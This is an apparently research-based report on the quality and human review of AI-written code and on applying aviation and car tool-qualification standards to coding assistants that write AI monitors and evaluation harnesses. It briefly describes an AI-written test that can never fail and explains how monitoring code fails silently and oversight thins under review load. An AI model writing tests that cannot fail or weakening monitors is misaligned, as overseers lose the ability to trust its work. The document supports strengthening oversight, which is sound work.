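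Editing may explain some of the disagreement. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers select and revise AI-written code before they keep it, so the code in finished projects differs from what a model first produces. If so, the good results depend partly on people having time to read the code.

Hidden AI use adds uncertainty to all these comparisons. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined two methods and found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code in one large archive. Searching only for the tool's own account would have found 3.3% of them. Developers who label their AI-written code may also be more careful than those who don't, which would make labelled code look better than the rest.

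AI-written code in finished projects appears to be about as reliable as human-written code, with more variation between languages and types of fault than between AI and human authors. This is less reassuring for a whole company than for a single script, because AI also increases the amount of code to check.

### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by how many pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

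The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters had been far more productive even before they used AI. The design is called difference-in-differences, and it is "staggered" because the developers adopted AI at different times. The estimate can still be wrong if people changed other habits in the month they adopted AI.

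Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a rise of roughly 1.5 times to AI, with considerable uncertainty about the size. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Total volume grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company had more active developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

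Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went.

| Type of human review | Of every 100 pull requests before | Of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more changes than before, so careful review did not fall sharply. But the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewers probably checked many of those, since the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Whether an AI reviewer is an adequate replacement depends on which faults it misses, which He and colleagues did not measure.

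Developers who write more code can produce more faults in total, even if the code has fewer faults per line. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the researchers' model implies that developers changed about 2.25 times as many lines as before they adopted AI. If all the new code had 26% fewer alerts per line, as in the study by Mao and colleagues, each developer would still produce about 1.7 times as many alerts. This estimate combines results from very different settings, but it shows why lower fault rates may not reduce the work of finding faults.

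The company's quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier merged change, fell slightly across the company, and individual developers' shares did not rise after they adopted AI. Developers also followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features.

Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones, and the researchers had no records that could distinguish these explanations. They read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts don't capture all defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

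After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. These results suggest that AI-written changes need at least as much human attention as others, which is a problem when the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers.

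The work may also fall on the people who are hardest for a company to replace. Xu and Poonacha K. (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found that the core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own after GitHub Copilot was introduced. On a team that tests AI models, their equivalents are the people who know the evaluation harness well enough to notice when a plausible change is wrong.

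The company that He and colleagues studied had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains in output. The growth in unreviewed changes still adds plausibility to Anthropic's warning that teams may accept code they don't fully understand, but it doesn't show that this has happened in Anthropic's evaluation software.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

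Heavy workloads might lead people to review AI-written code less closely, and so might habit. A reviewer who has approved 50 harmless changes from a coding agent may only glance at the next one.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this pattern in 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of people's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth.

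In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everybody. The agents' later pull requests were also no smaller than their earlier ones. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments declined most.

Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than justified trust, because a reviewer with justified trust would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. However, comments are weak evidence of how long a reviewer looked, because they record the problems and questions the reviewer had. If the agents improved, as their makers intended with that year's updates, careful reviewers would also have had less to comment on. The researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code got better, and they acknowledge that better code could make the rising approval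 reasonable.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend among merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%.

Both trends could be real, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured how reviewers behaved. A project could require a person to approve every change an agent makes and still get quick, uncritical approvals. The periods also differ, since the data in *Habituation at the Gate* end in July 2025, when the other trend was only beginning.

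The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had asked the agent to make it. The figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems better for oversight, because someone who asked for "faster logging" and got it has probably already decided what to check.

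Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests from agents and found that 61% had no recorded review. Another 23% had reviews only from AI tools, so people visibly took part in just 16%. But in projects that had both agents' and human-written pull requests, human participation was similarly low for both, at 30.1% for the agents' and 30.8% for the human-written ones.

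About 26% of human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written ones. Instructing a tool can be useful oversight, but it differs from judging independently whether a change is right. Duma and colleagues point out that people can inspect code without leaving a comment, so the counts measure recorded activity, not how carefully anyone read the code.

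Reviewers' own accounts are more encouraging. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. However, respondents reported much the same range of checks for both, and a survey cannot show whether busy reviewers do what they say they do.

The studies by Yu, Duma and Mazloomzadeh and their colleagues all use AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, so their results are not fully independent. AIDev also leaves out much of the work that developers do with an agent on their own computers. Khosravani and Mockus searched commits to find projects that use Claude Code, and estimate that a count based on pull requests would miss 79% of them. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code to repair the tests of Claude Opus 4.6, so studies based on AIDev are a poor guide to that kind of work.

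### Sorting changes by risk before review

Companies that cannot review everything have to choose what people will read. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions about code review to find out what software developers think is happening. One common suggestion was to sort changes by risk, requiring a person to approve important changes and leaving routine ones to automated checks.

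This is a small-scale risk tier, and it can have the same weakness as legal risk tiers. A change to a login system obviously deserves a person's attention, but a change that makes logging faster looks routine even if twenty monitors depend on the logs. A company could avoid the problem by reviewing its tests, monitors and logging code as strictly as the systems they check. That would take fairly little work if such code is a small part of the total and somebody keeps an accurate list of it.

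The writers also worried that AI-written code, which tends to look tidy and conventional, can lead reviewers to approve it with less scrutiny. Others described treating every AI-written line with suspicion and taking much longer to review it. These are opinions, some from companies selling review tools, and Agarwal and colleagues present them as hypotheses to test.

### Why reverts reveal little about monitoring code

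A stable revert rate is reasonably reassuring for an ordinary product. If a change breaks a payment page, customers complain within hours and an engineer undoes it. If AI had led to many more faults of this kind, He and colleagues would probably have seen more reverts.

When monitoring code fails, people may not notice, because fewer alerts look like good news. They may miss a test that passes when it should fail for the same reason. Developers revert a change only if they notice the fault and trace it to that change, so the revert rate depends on how visible faults are as well as how common they are.

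The revert rate is *f* × *p*, where *f* is the share of changes that are faulty and *p* is the share of faulty changes that people notice and undo. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes to its website and 1,000 to its monitoring code. Twenty of the website changes are faulty, and people notice and undo 80% of them, or 16. Sixty of the monitoring changes are faulty, but people notice and undo only 10% of them, or 6. The monitoring code has three times as many faults but fewer than half as many reverts.

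A rise in the revert rate for monitoring code can also go unnoticed in a company-wide average. Suppose monitoring code accounts for 200 of a company's 10,000 changes, and the revert rate is 1% for all types of code. If the rate for monitoring code triples to 3%, the company-wide rate rises only from 1.00% to 1.04%, which nobody would notice among ordinary monthly variation.

People also fix some kinds of fault faster than others. An alert that goes off falsely every hour annoys them until they fix it, but nothing prompts them to fix one that never goes off. Over time, the faults left in a monitoring system will tend to be those that make it alert too rarely, even if the coding assistant made both kinds of mistake equally often.

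Tracing bugs back from their fixes, as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did, has the same limitation, because it finds only faults that somebody has fixed. Static analysis doesn't depend on anyone noticing a failure, but it finds only patterns its makers already know to be bad. It would not flag the hiring company's logging code, which was valid but didn't suit that company's process.

### AI-written tests

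Coding agents already write a good deal of the code that tests other code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a study by Hora and colleagues of more than 48,000 commits by coding agents. About 23% of those commits changed test files, compared with 13% of human commits.

The agents also used mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real components, more often than humans did. In the study, 36% of agents' commits added or changed a mock, compared with 26% of human commits. (These are presumably shares of the commits that changed tests, since 36% is larger than 23%.) Mocks are a normal part of testing, because a real payment service or database may be slow or expensive to use. But a test of logging code that uses a mock in place of the real storage will pass even if the real storage rejects a tenth of the records. The study did not show that the agents' mocks hid faults in this way.

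Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also cite a manual study of 333 bugs in AI-written code. The most common causes were misunderstanding the task and overlooking unusual cases, and developers also considered these bugs the hardest to find and fix. Leaving rejected applicants out of a log is an example of overlooking an unusual case, since the code handles the usual applicant correctly but omits the one who never receives a score.

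None of these studies reports separate results for evaluation harnesses, monitoring code or training pipelines. Liu and colleagues excluded test files from their analysis of code quality, and He and colleagues studied one company's code as a whole. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. That company's records are among the most recent, but they end in April 2026, and coding models have improved since then.

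Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment. They could ask engineers and coding assistants to write monitors for the same system, then feed each monitor the same set of known harmful events and count how many it misses. To test human review, they could plant faults in the monitors, as Chen did with τ-bench's scoring software, and tell half of the reviewers that AI wrote the code. This would measure missed events and missed faults directly, without relying on somebody to notice a silent failure months later.

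## How aviation and car safety standards grade software tools

Before engineers who build aircraft and cars rely on a software tool, they have to work out how its mistakes could affect the product. Their safety standards sort tools into levels, much as risk-tier rules sort AI systems, but a tool's level depends on what it helps to build. A program that generates code for a flight-control computer may need extensive evidence that it works, while the same program needs none when it generates code for the reading lights. Engineers call producing this evidence "tool qualification."

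Committees wrote these standards for compilers, code generators and test programs, years before coding assistants existed. They show how a tiered framework can take downstream effects into account, but they are not evidence that AI-written code has caused an accident.

### Aviation's five levels

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-330 is its companion standard for software tools. The American organization RTCA published both in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same texts under different numbers.

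Engineers first give the aircraft's software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a crash, and level D is for software whose failure would be a minor problem. They then sort each tool by three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. Example: a program that turns engineers' diagrams into code.
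- Criterion 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the team uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other step. Example: a code analyser whose clean result lets the team skip certain tests.
- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error, but its result replaces no other step. Example: a program that runs tests and reports which ones passed.

DO-178C has a table, reproduced by the testing company Rapita Systems, that combines the criteria with the software's level to give a tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the strictest.

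| | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two publishing bodies. Most tools are TQL-5, and their users do not have to show how the tools were developed.

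The table ranks inserting an error as much worse than missing one. This makes sense if a product goes through several checks, because a missed error does harm only if somebody made it and every other check misses it too. Criterion 2 covers the case where the team has removed one of those other checks.

The same distinction would be useful for AI. If a company skips tests by human experts whenever a model scores low on an automated test of dangerous abilities, the evaluation harness that runs the automated test meets something like criterion 2. If the experts test the model regardless of its score, the harness is closer to criterion 3, and a fault in it is less dangerous.

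### How a tool inherits its level

DO-330 also covers tools that people use to build other tools. If the first tool could insert an error into the second, it takes the second tool's level, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains in another paper. If it could only miss an error, it is TQL-5, the lowest level. The standard does not require anyone to qualify the tools used to build or check a TQL-5 tool.

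By analogy, suppose a coding assistant repairs a harness that helps to test a system as critical as level A software. If the harness meets criterion 2, it is TQL-4, and the assistant is too unless somebody independently verifies the repair. If the harness meets only criterion 3, the assistant needs no qualification. Anthropic used benchmark scores to rule out a capability threshold, which comes close to criterion 2 because a low enough score made further investigation seem unnecessary. Under a rule like aviation's, the company would have had to qualify Claude Opus 4.6 for repairing those benchmarks or verify the repairs.

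Engineers use dozens of tools, so DO-178C limits this inheritance with two exemptions. A tool needs no qualification if nobody uses it to meet any of the standard's objectives, or if somebody independently verifies its output. Under the second exemption, aircraft makers usually don't qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program anyway.

The levels also leave out a tool's access to other systems. A vulnerability scanner like Trivy would probably be TQL-5 at most, because the worst error its reports can make is to miss a problem. But attackers used Trivy to steal the keys they then used to alter LiteLLM. Aviation has separate security standards, and a version of these levels for AI would need such standards too.

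### The levels for cars

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, covers tools. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) sets out the two questions in part 8. Bagnara is a professor at the University of Parma and also runs the technical side of a company that makes a code checker.

The team first grades the tool's impact. The grade is TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one. In all other cases it is TI2, according to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*.

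The second question is how confident the team can be that its process will prevent or detect the tool's errors. The two answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

| | TD1: high confidence in detection | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: low or unknown confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

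A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The name is confusing because, in Bagnara's definition, the level is how much confidence the team needs to have in the tool, so TCL1 is the least demanding. *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, by the consultancy Validas, reverses this and calls TCL1 the highest confidence level, but also says it requires no qualification.

The car part's safety level, which runs from A to D with D the strictest, affects how the team should qualify a tool that needs qualification, but it does not change the tool's TCL. For a TCL3 tool used on parts at level C or D, the standard most strongly recommends testing the tool for its intended use or choosing one developed to a safety standard, and it gives less weight to a long record of successful use.

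IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, sorts tools into three classes, which Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* compares with the other schemes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can directly or indirectly contribute to the running program. T2 tools test or check the program, so they can miss a defect but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can end up in the program. A coding assistant that writes code for the product belongs in T3, even though it may look like a text editor.

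### A coding assistant under the car standard

Suppose a company makes power steering in which an electric motor helps the driver turn the wheel. A monitor has to switch the motor off if the motor pushes much harder than the driver intended. An unexpected turn at high speed could kill people, so the monitor is at level D. An engineer asks a coding assistant to write the monitor's code.

The code compares the motor's force with a limit every few milliseconds. But if the force sensor stops sending readings, the code keeps using the last one. A motor that goes wrong just after its sensor fails will therefore look normal.

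The assistant's impact is TI2 because it can introduce an error like this one into a safety-related part. Its TCL depends on what happens after it writes the code.

In one version of the story, a second engineer writes tests from the safety requirements without seeing the code. The tests cover sensors that freeze, stop sending data or send absurd values. A third engineer checks the code line by line against the same requirements. The company has good evidence that these steps catch nearly all faults, so detection is rated TD1, the assistant is rated TCL1, and nobody has to qualify it.

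In another version, the assistant also writes the tests, which contain the same assumption that the sensor always sends a fresh reading. The first engineer skims the code, sees that every test has passed, and approves it. The company has little reason to think these steps would catch the fault, so detection is rated TD3 and the assistant TCL3. The company then has to qualify the assistant or improve the checks.

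Both versions have the same assistant, code and fault, and their grades differ only because of the review. This makes the grade much more informative than a tier based on the assistant's intended purpose. But the grade is only as reliable as the company's judgement of its own reviewers, and studies of ordinary software projects found that many AI-written changes got little or no visible human review.

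The standard sensibly assigns TD3 when a company doesn't know how good its checks are. A company that wanted to claim TD1 could plant faults in monitoring code and count how many its reviewers and tests find. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites the rule of thumb that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that its checks miss fewer than 1% of faults, the company would have to catch about 300 planted faults in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to faults resembling the planted ones. As worded in Bagnara's account, TD1 requires a "high degree of confidence" but the standard sets no number, so a company could claim TD1 on much weaker evidence.

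### Why language models are hard to qualify

In the TCL3 version, the company can still qualify the assistant, but qualification suits a fixed tool with specified behaviour. DO-330 requires a document that defines what the tool should do, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting faults, and controls that keep developers on the qualified version. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a program that checks software mathematically, lists these requirements and warns that each release that changes the program's capabilities may need qualification again. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that this is a particular problem for language models, because qualification is slow and expensive while the models change quickly.

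A company could avoid some of this by keeping one version of a model whose weights are public and running it with settings that always give the same answer to the same prompt. It would then miss later improvements. And as Tan notes, repeatable output is not necessarily valid, since a tool can make the same mistake every time.

The lack of a specification for AI coding tools is a harder problem. Compiler testers can start from the published definition of the programming language, and Bagnara estimates that a good compiler test suite contains tens of thousands of cases. No document defines the correct response to a prompt such as "write a monitor for the steering motor". Tests are also valid only if they use the company's exact configuration. Bagnara warns that changing a single compiler option can have important consequences, and every new prompt to a language model is a similar change.

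A company could instead estimate how often the assistant makes faulty programs by testing it on a large sample of typical tasks. By the same rule of thumb, showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its programs are faulty would take about 3,000 tasks without a fault. The result would apply only to that model and to tasks like those in the sample, and someone would still have to check whether each of the 3,000 programs was correct.

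Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, considers it "currently not feasible" to qualify language models under DO-330. Seres works for Astra Labs, which is developing a product to help companies use these models without qualifying them. Models have become much better at programming since that presentation in September 2025, but this improvement does not provide the missing specification or keep the version fixed.

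Seres also gives an example of an AI-written test that can never fail. The test is supposed to check a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature, but it gets the expected temperature by calling the same function, so it compares the function's answer with itself. Chen's faulty scores from τ-bench had a similar cause. A team that counted this test as a check on the assistant's code would overestimate its own ability to detect errors.

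### What regulators and standards bodies advise

If a company can't qualify the assistant, it can verify the output and leave the tool unqualified. Aviation regulators have mostly taken this approach.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), wrote in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This essentially applies the existing rule to AI. EASA has not finished its work on the subject. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a project separate from the agency's main rulemaking on AI, with both in a phase that lasts until 2027.

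The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) holds companies responsible for their products and their evidence of compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". It suggests that language models might eventually automate software development, testing and requirements tracing more reliably than people do these jobs by hand, but warns that the models can invent material. The FAA made research on this a high priority and mentioned that it might support an extension of DO-330. It does not seem to have issued specific rules since. According to the consultancy JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026), the agency has no rule or formal guidance for assessing an aircraft that AI helped to design, so such designs have to meet the same requirements as any other.

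ISO and IEC are drafting a technical specification, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using the Linux operating system in safety-critical products, reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The comment period on the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

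ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) recommends keeping a human in the loop until the qualification standards are updated, because a language model's results are probabilistic and do not fit a process that expects predictable tools. EASA's conference paper warns that a human in the loop is not enough unless that person has a clear and workable role. The two positions are compatible, but EASA's is more useful for the steering company, because a person approved the code in both versions of that example.

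### What it costs to verify everything

Safety engineers already spend much of their time on verification, which limits how much an assistant can help them. Suppose a piece of monitoring code takes 30 hours to write and 70 to verify. An assistant that makes writing five times as fast reduces the total from 100 hours to 76, so the team works only about 1.3 times as fast. Even instant writing would make the team only 1.4 times as fast.

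If verification takes a share *v* of the work and writing becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / (*v* + (1 − *v*)/*s*) times as fast. A team that reports a much larger gain either has found a faster way to verify code or is verifying it less thoroughly.

Now suppose the same team has to produce three times as much code without hiring anyone. It has about 33 hours for each piece. Writing takes 6, which leaves 27 for verification, down from 70. If the team graded the assistant TCL1 based on the 70-hour process, that grade is out of date, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

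The number of faults can also grow without changing the grade, even when verification does not get worse. Error detection is rated on the chance of catching a fault, not the number of faults, so the TCL stays the same however much code the team writes.

DO-178C gives aircraft makers some protection from unneeded AI-written code because it requires them to trace their code back to requirements. If an assistant adds thousands of lines that no requirement calls for, it creates a problem for the team. AI companies have no equivalent rule for their test and monitoring software, and they face more pressure to produce it quickly.

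#### Automated checks

One way to reduce the effort is to have a conventional tool check the assistant's work. DO-330 discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises a product like this that combines AI-written code with formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that code meets its specification. The proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code, and a computer can check it much faster than a person can read the code.

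Tan tried a similar approach on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, dividing the work into 17 units and deciding in advance how far to involve AI in each. An AI-written program that defined the part's shape had to pass 23 automatic checks before anyone could use it, and passed them all at the first attempt. The later stress calculations gave favourable numbers, but the evidence that the simulation was detailed enough did not meet Tan's standard, so under Tan's procedure those results went to an engineer instead of being passed. Tan both designed the method and ran this single trial, and does not claim that the method made the work faster or the wing safer.

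Automated checks are limited by the specification. Tan distinguishes a checker that works correctly from a specification that captures what people need. In the hiring example, the specification might have been "save a record whenever the software scores an applicant". A proof would confirm that the logging code did this, but the logs would still omit the 350 people the software rejected before scoring.

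Even thorough testing can miss some of the code that runs. Bagnara describes unit tests that fully cover a program's source code, by a strict measure used in aviation, but cover only 50–80% of the instructions the compiler generates from it. An assistant's code is easier to check than compiled code in one respect, because people can read it.

#### AI reviewers

Another AI model could replace the human reviewer, but under aviation's rules it would count as a tool that could miss an error, so the company would have to qualify it or verify its work. Qualifying it as a reviewer, at TQL-4 or TQL-5, would be far less demanding than qualifying it to write critical code at TQL-1. The company would still need a fixed version of the model and a definition of what it should find.

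Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent checks. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that the models' errors were substantially correlated. The study also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies made them.

Human reviewers share blind spots too. Tan cites research showing that both experts and beginners become complacent about automation, and that training alone does not prevent the resulting mistakes. A company that relies on people to verify everything therefore needs to measure how well they do so.

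### Who would assign the grades elsewhere

Bagnara stresses that a tool's user is ultimately responsible for choosing and qualifying it. The tool's maker can supply test results and documents, but only the user knows what the tool is for and what happens to its output. Bagnara therefore dismisses claims about "certified tools" as marketing. Under the car standard, an independent party then reviews the user's assessment. In aviation, the regulator can examine the evidence before approving the aircraft.

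Makers of coding assistants can't answer for everything their customers build, which is one difficulty in extending the EU AI Act to these tools. A rule like the car standard's would address this by having the company that sells the hiring software grade its own use of the assistant. The assistant's maker would only have to provide evidence, perhaps through a supplier agreement under Article 25(4). An engineer who used the same assistant to make a card game would have no duties under the rule.

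Outside regulated industries, no one currently has to grade software tools this way. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have quality control procedures, but not to classify its development tools. An AI company that uses a coding agent to write its monitors can decide for itself whether to assess what would happen if the agent made a mistake.

An AI standards body could build on DO-330, which was written to be independent of any one industry so that others could adopt it. AdaCore explains that a field has to declare that the document applies, write its own criteria for tools, and say how those criteria lead to the five levels. The last step would be difficult for AI, because aviation's levels depend on how critical the product is. The Act puts hiring software and AI safety components in surgery into the same high-risk tier, and a company's capability tiers cover its models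 but not the harnesses and monitors around them. Before assigning levels, someone would have to decide which oversight failures are the most serious.

A steering manufacturer has an incentive to overrate its reviewers, because claiming TD1 saves it the cost of qualifying the assistant. An AI company has further incentives if it also makes the assistant and is rushing to release the model that the monitors are meant to watch. An outside reviewer could ask for the results of a planted-fault test, which would be harder to exaggerate than a general statement that engineers review all AI-written code.
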